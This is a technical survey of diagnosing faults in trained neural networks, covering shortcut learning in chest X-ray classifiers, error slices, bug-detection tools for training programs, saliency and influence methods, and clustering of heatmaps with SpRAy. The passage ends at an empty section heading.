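# Fault diagnosis of deep networks: from explaining single predictions to understanding failures across a dataset

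## What counts as a fault in a deep network?

Fault diagnosis of deep networks is the study of where, how and why trained neural networks go wrong. A deep network computes its outputs from numerical weights, often millions or billions, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit labelled examples. No engineer writes down the rule the network follows, so reading the code rarely reveals what is wrong with it. Diagnosis therefore examines the network's behaviour on data and the numbers inside it. Developers use the results to decide what to fix, and auditors use them to judge whether a model is fit for use.

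A much-studied case comes from chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier. It was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist on the team reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then marked every pneumothorax in the test images as drained or undrained, and the team scored the model on each group separately.

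The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). It was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. The model therefore did better on patients whom doctors were already treating than on those with an untreated pneumothorax, which can kill.

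Size could explain a gap like this, since doctors may be more likely to drain large collapses, which are easier to see. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tests this on only the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces. The team froze the weights of eight large pretrained image networks and trained a single added layer on top of each. Where a chest tube was present, two of the models found 96.7% and 95.6% of these small collapses. Where there was no tube, all eight did no better than guessing. Retraining the whole network helped, but the best result the team highlights was still only 72%. Size is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the result does not show that the pretrained networks alone are at fault, because the added layer was trained on images in which 74% of positive cases and 11% of negative ones had a tube.

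### Failure, error and fault

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, sets out the vocabulary that engineers of dependable computer systems use for such cases. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error may never reach the output.

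In the pneumothorax classifier, the fault is the learned reliance on drains. An X-ray of an untreated patient activates it. The error is the resulting low score inside the network, and the failure is the answer "no pneumothorax". If the lung collapse is large enough that other evidence raises the score above the threshold, there is an error but no failure.

This scheme does not quite fit deep learning. In ordinary software a programmer can usually point to the faulty line, but the model's reliance on drains is spread over many weights and is itself caused by the training data, where drains and pneumothorax occur together. Here, "fault" means a defect in the learned behaviour, the training data or the training code, and "failure" means a wrong or unwanted output on a particular input. Machine-learning papers mostly call a failure an "error", and this report keeps that word in set phrases such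 as "error slice". A slice is a set of examples that share an attribute, and an error slice is one on which the model does markedly worse than on the rest of the data.

A network can have a fault that causes no failures in testing. If every pneumothorax in the test images had come with a drain, the classifier would have scored very well and been just as dangerous. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* reports a case close to this. The study sorted photographs of the retina into seven categories, and even a classical classifier working on one network's features reached 93.5% accuracy. The researchers then audited where the images came from. Every image of diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, came from a collection of files 1,024 pixels wide, and all the other images came from collections 512 pixels wide. A rule that used only file width told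 diabetic retinopathy from the rest correctly for 11,221 of 11,223 images. Test images from the same pool therefore could not show whether a network had learned signs of disease or traces of the source.

### Five aims

A complete diagnosis would detect that something is wrong, identify the affected inputs, describe them in terms people understand, find the cause, and repair it. In practice, the work often ends before all of these steps are done.

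The fault in the chest-drain case was hard to detect because the overall AUC of 0.87 closely matched the published figure and gave no reason for alarm. A specialist found it by reading wrong answers one after another, and a less attentive reader might have missed it. That reading also identified the affected images. A heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that contributed to one output, might have highlighted the drain in a single X-ray without showing how many patients were affected.

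Describing a group of missed cases with a phrase such as "pneumothorax without a drain" lets another hospital check for the same fault on its own images. However, an accurate description can still mislead about the cause. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) measured this difference on CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, first with the natural distribution of drains and then with the same share of drains in both sexes. The difference was significant in the first comparison (p < 0.001) but not in the second (p > 0.1). A non-significant difference doesn't prove that performance was equal, but much of the apparent sex fault was evidently the same drain fault.

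Changes to a network's design or training can reduce its reliance on drains. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, built a system that first outlines the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax, and reported comparable performance with and without drains. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, annotators marked the detached edge of the lung on the training images. The resulting algorithm reached an AUC of 0.877 on 3,062 X-rays, compared with at most 0.778 for established algorithms trained without such markings, and was significantly less biased towards drains. The algorithms also differed in architecture and training data, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the markings.

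### Data splits, embeddings and averages

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. The network learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices during development, such as when to stop training or which of several versions to keep. They set the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate performance on new inputs. Li and colleagues, for instance, used 64% of their data for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, and kept all images of each patient in the same part.

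Splitting the data by patient matters a good deal. *More slices, less truth*, a study of cross-sectional heart scans, compares published medical classifiers by how their makers split the data. Reported accuracy is usually above 95% when test images are chosen at random, but 60% to 90% when no patient has images in both the training and test sets. Near-identical images of one patient in both sets let a network score well by recognising the patient. Splitting by patient does not remove a quirk that runs through the whole pool of images, like the file widths in the retina study.

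Many diagnostic methods compare embeddings rather than raw inputs. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents an input, and similar inputs have embeddings that lie close together. The models that Li and colleagues tested turn each X-ray into a list of between 512 and 1,536 numbers. Failures that cluster together in this space may share a cause. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for such clusters with k-means, a simple algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. Among the test images with a pneumothorax, 17% of those in the cluster with many misses showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few, even though the algorithm had no labels for drains. On a set of bone X-rays, the same procedure barely separated the known subgroups.

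*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason why embeddings can be poor at revealing failures. Training pushes a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to its task, which may include the property that explains the failures. Sorting images by recorded attributes such as age or sex does not solve this problem, because hospital records do not log every difference in how a machine took the image.

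Weak groups escape notice in the first place because overall accuracy is a weighted average. If groups 1 to k make up shares p₁ to pₖ of the data and the model's accuracy on them is a₁ to aₖ, then

overall accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ.

If a model is right on half of a group that makes up 5% of its inputs and on 98% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 95.6%. A developer who sees only that figure has little reason to look further. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe a real example, a hip-fracture detector that found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 91.1% of the 81 that were cervical. By these figures, cervical fractures were an eighth of the cases but more than half of the misses.

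The shares in the formula depend only on the test set, so the same model gets a different score when the mix of patients changes. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, when run on a separate set of patients, did poorly on pneumothoraces without tubes and notably better as the proportion with tubes rose.

### Where error slices come from

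Rare subgroups are a common source of faults. A network sees few examples of them, and because training minimises an average error, mistakes on those examples add little to it. The cervical hip fractures fit this explanation. But a network can still do well on a rare group. On the bone X-rays, where the task was to tell normal from abnormal images, metal hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the AUC for that group was 0.98 against 0.91 overall, presumably because metal is easy to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore list subtle visual features as a separate cause. The two causes are hard to separate in their hip data, where the subtle fractures were also rare.

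A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. The drain is the standard medical example. Researchers can also plant such a link on purpose, so that they know the cause of the fault. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues selected celebrity photographs so that wearing eyeglasses and wearing a necktie correlated at 0.8, then trained a network to detect neckties. Among people without neckties, the network was correct for 99.1% overall but only 51.9% of those wearing glasses.

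Labels can also be noisy. Software extracted the labels of ChestX-ray14 from radiologists' written reports, and nobody checked them image by image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images taken after treatment still carry the positive label. In such an image, the drain may be the only thing left for a network to learn from, so poor labels and a spurious correlation can reinforce each other. In the bone X-rays, 92% of the images with a fracture were labeled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were, and the AUC for joint disease was 0.76.

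Bad labels in the test data make correct answers look like failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues show the 155 images that a standard network misclassified in a car-detection task, and several appear to be cars that the dataset labels as something else. In those cases the fault is in the data, and retraining the model would be the wrong response.

Attributes also overlap, so counting failures one attribute at a time can mislead. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that architectural distortion (a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue) raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly linked to misses, though density affected false alarms.

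### Bugs in training programs

Software engineers also use "fault diagnosis" for a related problem, finding the bug in a program that trains a network. One program posted on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow was meant to grade car crashes in photographs as minor, moderate or severe, but its accuracy was about 32%, roughly what guessing would give. It had three faults that did not stop it from running: the wrong number of output units, an activation function unsuited to three classes, and the wrong loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce).

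Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025) use this program to introduce their tool, DEFault, in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*. They repaired 60 programs from Stack Overflow and injected known bugs to produce 14,652 variants, 9,855 of them faulty. They counted a variant as faulty if its accuracy was significantly worse than the original's over repeated training runs. DEFault records signals at every epoch (one pass through the training data), including loss, accuracy, gradients, activations and hardware use. One classifier uses these signals to detect whether the program is faulty. Seven more assign the fault to categories such as the loss function, the optimiser or the layers. For two broad categories, a further step looks for the specific cause.

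On held-back variants, DEFault detected faults with 97% accuracy and categorised them with 92% accuracy. On 52 real programs, its recall was about 94% for detection and 63% for diagnosis. Diagnosis here meant naming the category of fault, and one correct category was enough when a program had several faults. DeepFD, the best earlier tool at naming the category, reached 53% on the same programs.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, can have bugs that leave fewer traces. In a widely used image-generation library, a change meant to speed up the model caused fine-tuning to update weights that no longer affected the output. Training finished and the loss fell, but the model behaved exactly as before. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) extends DEFault to such bugs. The extended tool, DEFault++, takes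 measurements inside each transformer component. On 5,556 labelled runs, its F1 score for detection, which combines precision and recall, was 0.826 for one family of transformers and 0.909 for the other, compared with 0.566 and 0.702 for the original DEFault. The models were small, with at most 125 million parameters. Of 11 real bugs the team reproduced, DEFault++ detected eight and found the root cause of four.

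The team also asked 21 developers to choose repairs for four bugs. They chose correctly 57.1% of the time unaided and 83.3% with the tool's diagnosis. For three of the four bugs, the tool identified the right component but the wrong root cause, so knowing which component was faulty apparently helped even without the correct cause.

In *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, Jahan (2026) tested how well such tools work on programs absent from their training data. The test used DynFault, a set of 5,542 training traces from 38 programs with injected bugs. When traces from the same program could appear in both the training and test sets, a simple classifier told four types of fault apart with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each type) of 0.469. When the test programs were kept out of training entirely, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.279, close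 to the 0.25 expected from guessing. The drop was larger, from above 0.65 to 0.32, for classifiers that used the features from DEFault and DeepFD and were of the same type as those tools use.

Much of the earlier success came from recognising the program rather than the fault. Given the same signals, a classifier correctly identified the program behind 62% of runs, out of 38 possible programs, against 2.6% by chance. In a six-type version of the test, Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, which destroyed any real information about faults, yet accuracy fell only from 0.47 to 0.41.

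Jahan (2026), in *Deep4ge*, reports a similar result for the easier task of telling faulty runs from correct ones. Deep4ge contains 14,227 runs from 59 programs. With whole programs held out, the best untuned baseline reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a classifier that always answers "faulty". Some signals do carry over to unseen programs. In DynFault, adding measurements of the loss's curvature at the start of training raised the AUC for spotting runs that blow up from 0.918 to 0.977 on such programs. That task is narrower than naming the bug, and the bugs in all these runs are artificial, so the size of the drop on natural bugs is still unknown.

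The following sections concern trained models. A model can be faulty even when its training program has no bugs. The pneumothorax classifier, for example, could have learned to rely on drains even if its training code worked as intended.

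## What does explaining one prediction reveal about a model's faults?

A radiologist read the pneumothorax classifier's mistakes one by one, which revealed its reliance on chest drains. Many interpretability methods are meant to help with this kind of reading by producing instance-level explanations, which describe why a model gave a particular output. The best-known kind is attribution, which gives every part of an input a score. Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, are attributions for images. Other methods rank the training examples behind a prediction, or test whether a class depends on a concept the user has named.

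### Heatmaps from gradients

The simplest heatmap uses the gradient. Let f(x) be the network's score for a class on image x, before conversion to a probability. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also gives the derivative of this score with respect to each pixel. The brightness of pixel i in the heatmap is |∂f/∂xᵢ|, so slightly changing a bright pixel would alter the score a lot. The method needs only one backward pass, but it can miss important pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces this weakness to saturation. When the evidence for a class is so strong that the score has levelled off, even an important pixel can have a gradient near zero.

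Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a reference image x′, often completely black, and blending it step by step into the real image. It averages the gradient along the way:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the line from x′ to x.

The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's outputs for the input x and the reference x′. They depend on the choice of reference. With a black reference, a black pixel always scores zero, even if its darkness affected the network's output. This is a drawback for X-rays, where air looks dark.

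The tests below also use two other variants, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added, which makes the map less speckled. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some feature. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the result to the size of the image, and because the grids are coarse, the map marks regions rather than pixels.

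### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues proposed, divides up the score itself instead of measuring its slope. As *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains, the output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its own activation. Each unit then hands its relevance down to the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

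Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above. If a unit with relevance 8 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes down 6 and 2. Each unit passes down all of its relevance, so the relevances in every layer, including the input, add up to the output score. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) applies the procedure to text. Some layers in its network keep only the largest of several values, and the unit with that value receives all the relevance.

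A split can add up to the correct total and still be wrong. Practitioners use several versions of the rule, including one that counts only positive contributions, and each can distribute the same total differently. Attribution methods in general often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some maps barely depend on the model. Guided backpropagation, which suppresses negative gradients during the backward pass, produces similar-looking maps even after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

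### Influential training examples

Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data. They estimate how the model's loss on one test example would change if a particular training example had been absent. Retraining without each example in turn would answer this directly, but at great cost. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that needs no retraining. Suppose training example z gets slightly more weight, ε. The trained weights then shift by about −ε H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it reflects how firmly the other examples hold the weights in place. Multiplying by the gradient of the test example's loss gives

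influence of z = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Removing z from n training examples is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the test loss changes by about −1/n times this influence. Sorting the training examples by this estimated change shows which ones supported the prediction and which worked against it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign convention, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

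Koh and Liang checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.86. They also tried the method on a fault they had planted. Their data on 20,000 diabetic patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been, and trained a logistic regression to predict readmission. The model misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not make the problem obvious, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when the researchers picked one misclassified child at random and ranked the training data by influence, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times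 as influential as the next example.

One failure led straight to the faulty part of the training data, which is a good result for an instance-level method. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and they needed the rest of the test set to show that many children were affected. Koh and Liang also leave open how to estimate the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as all patients from one hospital, because the approximation assumes that the model changes very little.

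### Testing for a named concept

Explanations that point to pixels or training examples leave people to work out what those pixels or examples have in common. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to a concept the user chooses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with stripes and zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then records the network's activations for both at a chosen layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector. For each zebra photograph, the method then computes whether the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs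 for which the zebra score would rise.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures each time, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV paper applied its method to a model that graded diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. The model often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). The TCAV score for level 1 was fairly high for aneurysms that are typical of a higher level, which fits this error, and the doctor consulted for the paper wanted the model to give those aneurysms less importance. Unlike a heatmap, the TCAV score covers a whole class. However, it counts correct and incorrect predictions alike, and it records only whether the concept raises the model's score for the class, not by how much. Connecting the TCAV score to the error required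 knowing separately which grades the model confused. The user must also think of the concept before testing it.

### From one explanation to a diagnosis

A heatmap that highlights the drain in one X-ray shows only that the drain mattered for that output. To diagnose a fault, a developer must know how often the model relies on drains and how often it is right when it does. Since most of the positive test images show a drain, relying on it usually gives the correct answer. The developer also needs evidence that this reliance causes the errors, such as a change in the output when the drain is removed from the image.

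Heatmaps of the failures may not help either. The classifier typically fails on an untreated pneumothorax, where the image contains no drain for a heatmap to highlight. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates the problem with an artificial patch planted in training images of animals. Grad-CAM on a misclassified test image could not reveal the patch, because the test image did not contain it. Finding the cause required locating the regions of the training images that had driven the prediction.

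Developers can't necessarily measure how often a fault occurs by adding up heatmaps. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) point out that a score of 5 on one input may not mean the same as a score of 5 on another. They tested saliency methods on artificial logic problems, where they could work out which inputs carried information. Many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero, and these scores sometimes varied strongly.

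*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, includes a simple check on whether a cue misleads a model. It selects examples that contain the cue but whose correct label contradicts it, measures how often the model still predicts the label associated with the cue, and compares this rate with that on examples without the cue. For the chest X-rays, the selected examples would be images that show a drain but no pneumothorax. If the model classifies these as positive significantly more often than images without a drain, the reliance is producing errors. The check needs many labelled examples but no heatmap. A significant difference could still come from something that accompanies the cue, so *UNMASK* uses the check only to choose which cues to test further with altered inputs.

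Heatmaps alone cannot provide causal evidence. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen reference. The scores from these methods are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

### Tests with planted faults

In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from heatmaps what a model relies on. The team trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them wrong. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to determine whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at heatmaps from two methods and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. These participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would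 give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test with networks trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the answer switched to the class that had carried it in training. They called a network spurious if this share, the spurious score, was above 0.85. Normal networks scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

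The team then compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity, on which they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty model's heatmap, on an image containing the signal, with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High values are good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and normal models' heatmaps on images without the signal. High values are bad, because a person who looks only at ordinary images would then see nothing unusual.
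- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images with the signal. High values are again bad, since the heatmap of a normal model would then also seem to show reliance on it.

The known-signal measure for the tag on hand X-rays ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four heatmap methods, so the heatmaps picked out a visible signal when it was present. For the blur, the same measure ranged from 0.13 to 0.21. The false-alarm measure for the tag was 0.51 to 0.68, so heatmaps of normal models often highlighted a tag that the models were not using.

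The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Guided backpropagation scored 0.75 for the tag, which suggests its maps would raise no suspicion. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the team's own scale. Their maps differed between faulty and normal models, but the score doesn't distinguish differences caused by the tag from ordinary variation between training runs. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods could conclusively detect an unknown signal.

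TCAV detected the tag and the stripe, but not the blur, when the team tested for each specifically. Scores for ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, did not differ detectably between faulty and normal models. Influence rankings were similarly limited, because someone first had to choose a test image that contained the signal. Given such an image, more of the top-ranked training images carried the signal for a faulty model than for a normal one. The team computed these rankings on simpler linear models trained to imitate the networks, because influence estimates for deep networks can be inaccurate.

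Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, then rated whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
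|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Unwarned participants never conclusively rejected a faulty model. They rated it lower with an explanation than without one, and the difference was statistically significant, but their ratings fell only to the midpoint of the scale. Of the warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model. The study supports using explanations to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, but gives little reason to expect that explanations will prompt the suspicion in the first place.

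### Signals that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between types of explanation. They propose replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted artefact (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

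Every type of explanation scored above 0.5. On dSprites, a collection of simple two-dimensional shapes, heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and influential examples between 0.80 and 0.89. On images of three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps scored at least 0.987 for all three artefacts, while influential examples scored between 0.68 and 0.87. A third type, which extracts concepts from the network's activations, scored lower on both datasets. Faulty networks could be identified from the heatmaps of three-dimensional shapes at least 98% of the time, even when the images lacked the artefact and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those heatmaps that a person might have used.

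So heatmaps can contain information about an unknown fault, a question the Adebayo study could not settle. The classifier extracted that information by learning from 140 networks, each labelled as faulty or sound with respect to the artefact in question. A developer with one model and no suspected fault has no such labelled set. The artificial shapes are also much simpler than medical images, and the scores varied considerably between the two collections.

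### Heatmaps at a new hospital

A hospital that installs an image classifier needs to know which outputs are wrong, whatever the cause. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps help identify real errors, without planted signals. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, the collection used for the pneumothorax classifier. They tested both models on 25,554 X-rays from the original hospital (the NIH Clinical Center), Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Counting each possible finding on each X-ray as one decision gave 303,768 decisions per model.

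Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected only 0.8% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4% at NIH, although it still ranked X-rays with edema above those without it fairly well. It missed so many cases because its decision threshold did not suit the new hospital. A heatmap could hardly have revealed this problem, since Grad-CAM explains the model's score and does not use the threshold.

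The researchers first checked whether the maps pointed to the right place. On 520 Stanford findings whose locations radiologists had marked, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the correct region 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists reached 88.8%. Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's map correctly located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at NIH, but thickening of the lung's lining in only 5.3% of cases in Hanoi.

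A map that misses its target might still be useful if it looked different when the model was wrong. To test this, the team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of the heatmap's total inside the chest region ÷ share of the image that the region covers.

A value of 1 means the map is no more concentrated on the chest than on the rest of the image. For the convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for both correct and incorrect flags. The maps for wrong answers usually looked anatomically sensible.

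The main comparison was with the model's own confidence, measured by how far its score was from the threshold and how closely its outputs for an image and its mirror image agreed. The team fitted two error detectors on NIH data, one using confidence alone and the other using both confidence and enrichment. For flagged findings, adding enrichment raised AUC by at most 0.0048, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. In Hanoi, enrichment lowered the AUC of the convolutional network's detector by 0.023.

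That loss occurred because the relation between map concentration and errors reversed between NIH and Hanoi. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to count concentration against a flag. In Hanoi, they were more often right. Enrichment alone separated correct from incorrect flags with an AUC of 0.618 there, compared with 0.484 at NIH. LIME and SHAP, two explanation methods that work differently from Grad-CAM, showed a similar change. A rule such as "trust the flag if the map looks right" could therefore help at one hospital and mislead at another, and staff would need labelled local cases to tell which.

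Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings. Enrichment was close to chance within each finding at both NIH and Hanoi, so the pooled figures largely reflect which findings the model flagged and how often each flag was wrong. Label quality may also have contributed. Five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas the NIH labels are noisy, so some "false alarms" at NIH were probably real findings.

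The maps depended on what the networks had learned, since they changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the final layer. But for the convolutional network, the values in the full map, before Grad-CAM discards the negative ones, add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Their total therefore gives the same information as the model's confidence, and only the location of the evidence could add anything. Location revealed little about errors, because the evidence for a confident false alarm also lies inside the chest.

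The negative result is limited because the study examined only one summary of each map and did not test how radiologists would use the maps. Refitting the detector on labelled local cases helped with missed findings, raising AUC by up to 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, but it did not help with false alarms at any site. Confidence was only a modest guide, but it worked better than map concentration for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Keeping the more confident half of that network's flags cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50.3%.

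Averaged across many patients, the heatmaps differed between hospitals. The convolutional network's maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. A hospital could use such averages to detect, without any labels, that its patients or images differ from those the model was tested on, though the direction of the shift would not indicate whether the model had become less reliable. The shift is a property of the population, so it is visible only when someone compares many explanations, by averaging or clustering them.

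## Can many single explanations be combined into an account of the model?

The simplest way to combine heatmaps is to average them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, averaged the heatmaps that one image classifier produced for boats and found that the relevance gathered along the bottom of the picture. The classifier recognised boats by the water around them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching people's reactions, and researchers use the name for models that get right answers from a spurious cue.)

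The average is informative here because the classifier relied on water for almost every boat, and the water is nearly always in the same place. Averaging is less useful when a model recognises some members of a class in one way and the rest in another. The average then mixes the two groups without identifying which images belong to each, whereas clustering separates them.

### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

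The same paper introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps of one class at a time. It first computes a heatmap for every image of the class with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the pixels. It then shrinks each map to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell, so that maps of differently shaped images can be compared. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave much the same results.

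The next step builds a graph with one node per heatmap. Two heatmaps get a link if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, where k is the logarithm of the number of images. Let W be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 everywhere else, and let D be the diagonal matrix that records how many links each heatmap has. The graph's Laplacian is

L = D − W.

Its eigenvalues indicate how many groups the graph contains. To see why, give each heatmap i a number vᵢ. Then

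vᵀLv = sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all linked pairs,

which is small when linked heatmaps have similar numbers. If the graph consists of two parts with no links between them, giving every heatmap in one part a 1 and every heatmap in the other a 0 makes the sum exactly zero. Each separate part therefore contributes one eigenvalue of zero.

In real data, a few links usually join the parts, so the corresponding eigenvalues are slightly above zero. The sudden jump after them is called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it is the number of clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with points drawn from four bell curves. When the curves do not overlap, four eigenvalues are zero. With some overlap, these four rise a little, but the gap after them stays clear. With heavy overlap, the gap disappears.

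The eigenvectors give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, and an algorithm such as k-means clusters the heatmaps by these coordinates. The team used a normalised version of L, which lets them compare classes of different sizes. A person then looks through the images and heatmaps in each cluster and guesses what they have in common. The last step is to alter some inputs and check whether the model's output changes as it should if the guess is right.

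### A source tag and a padded border

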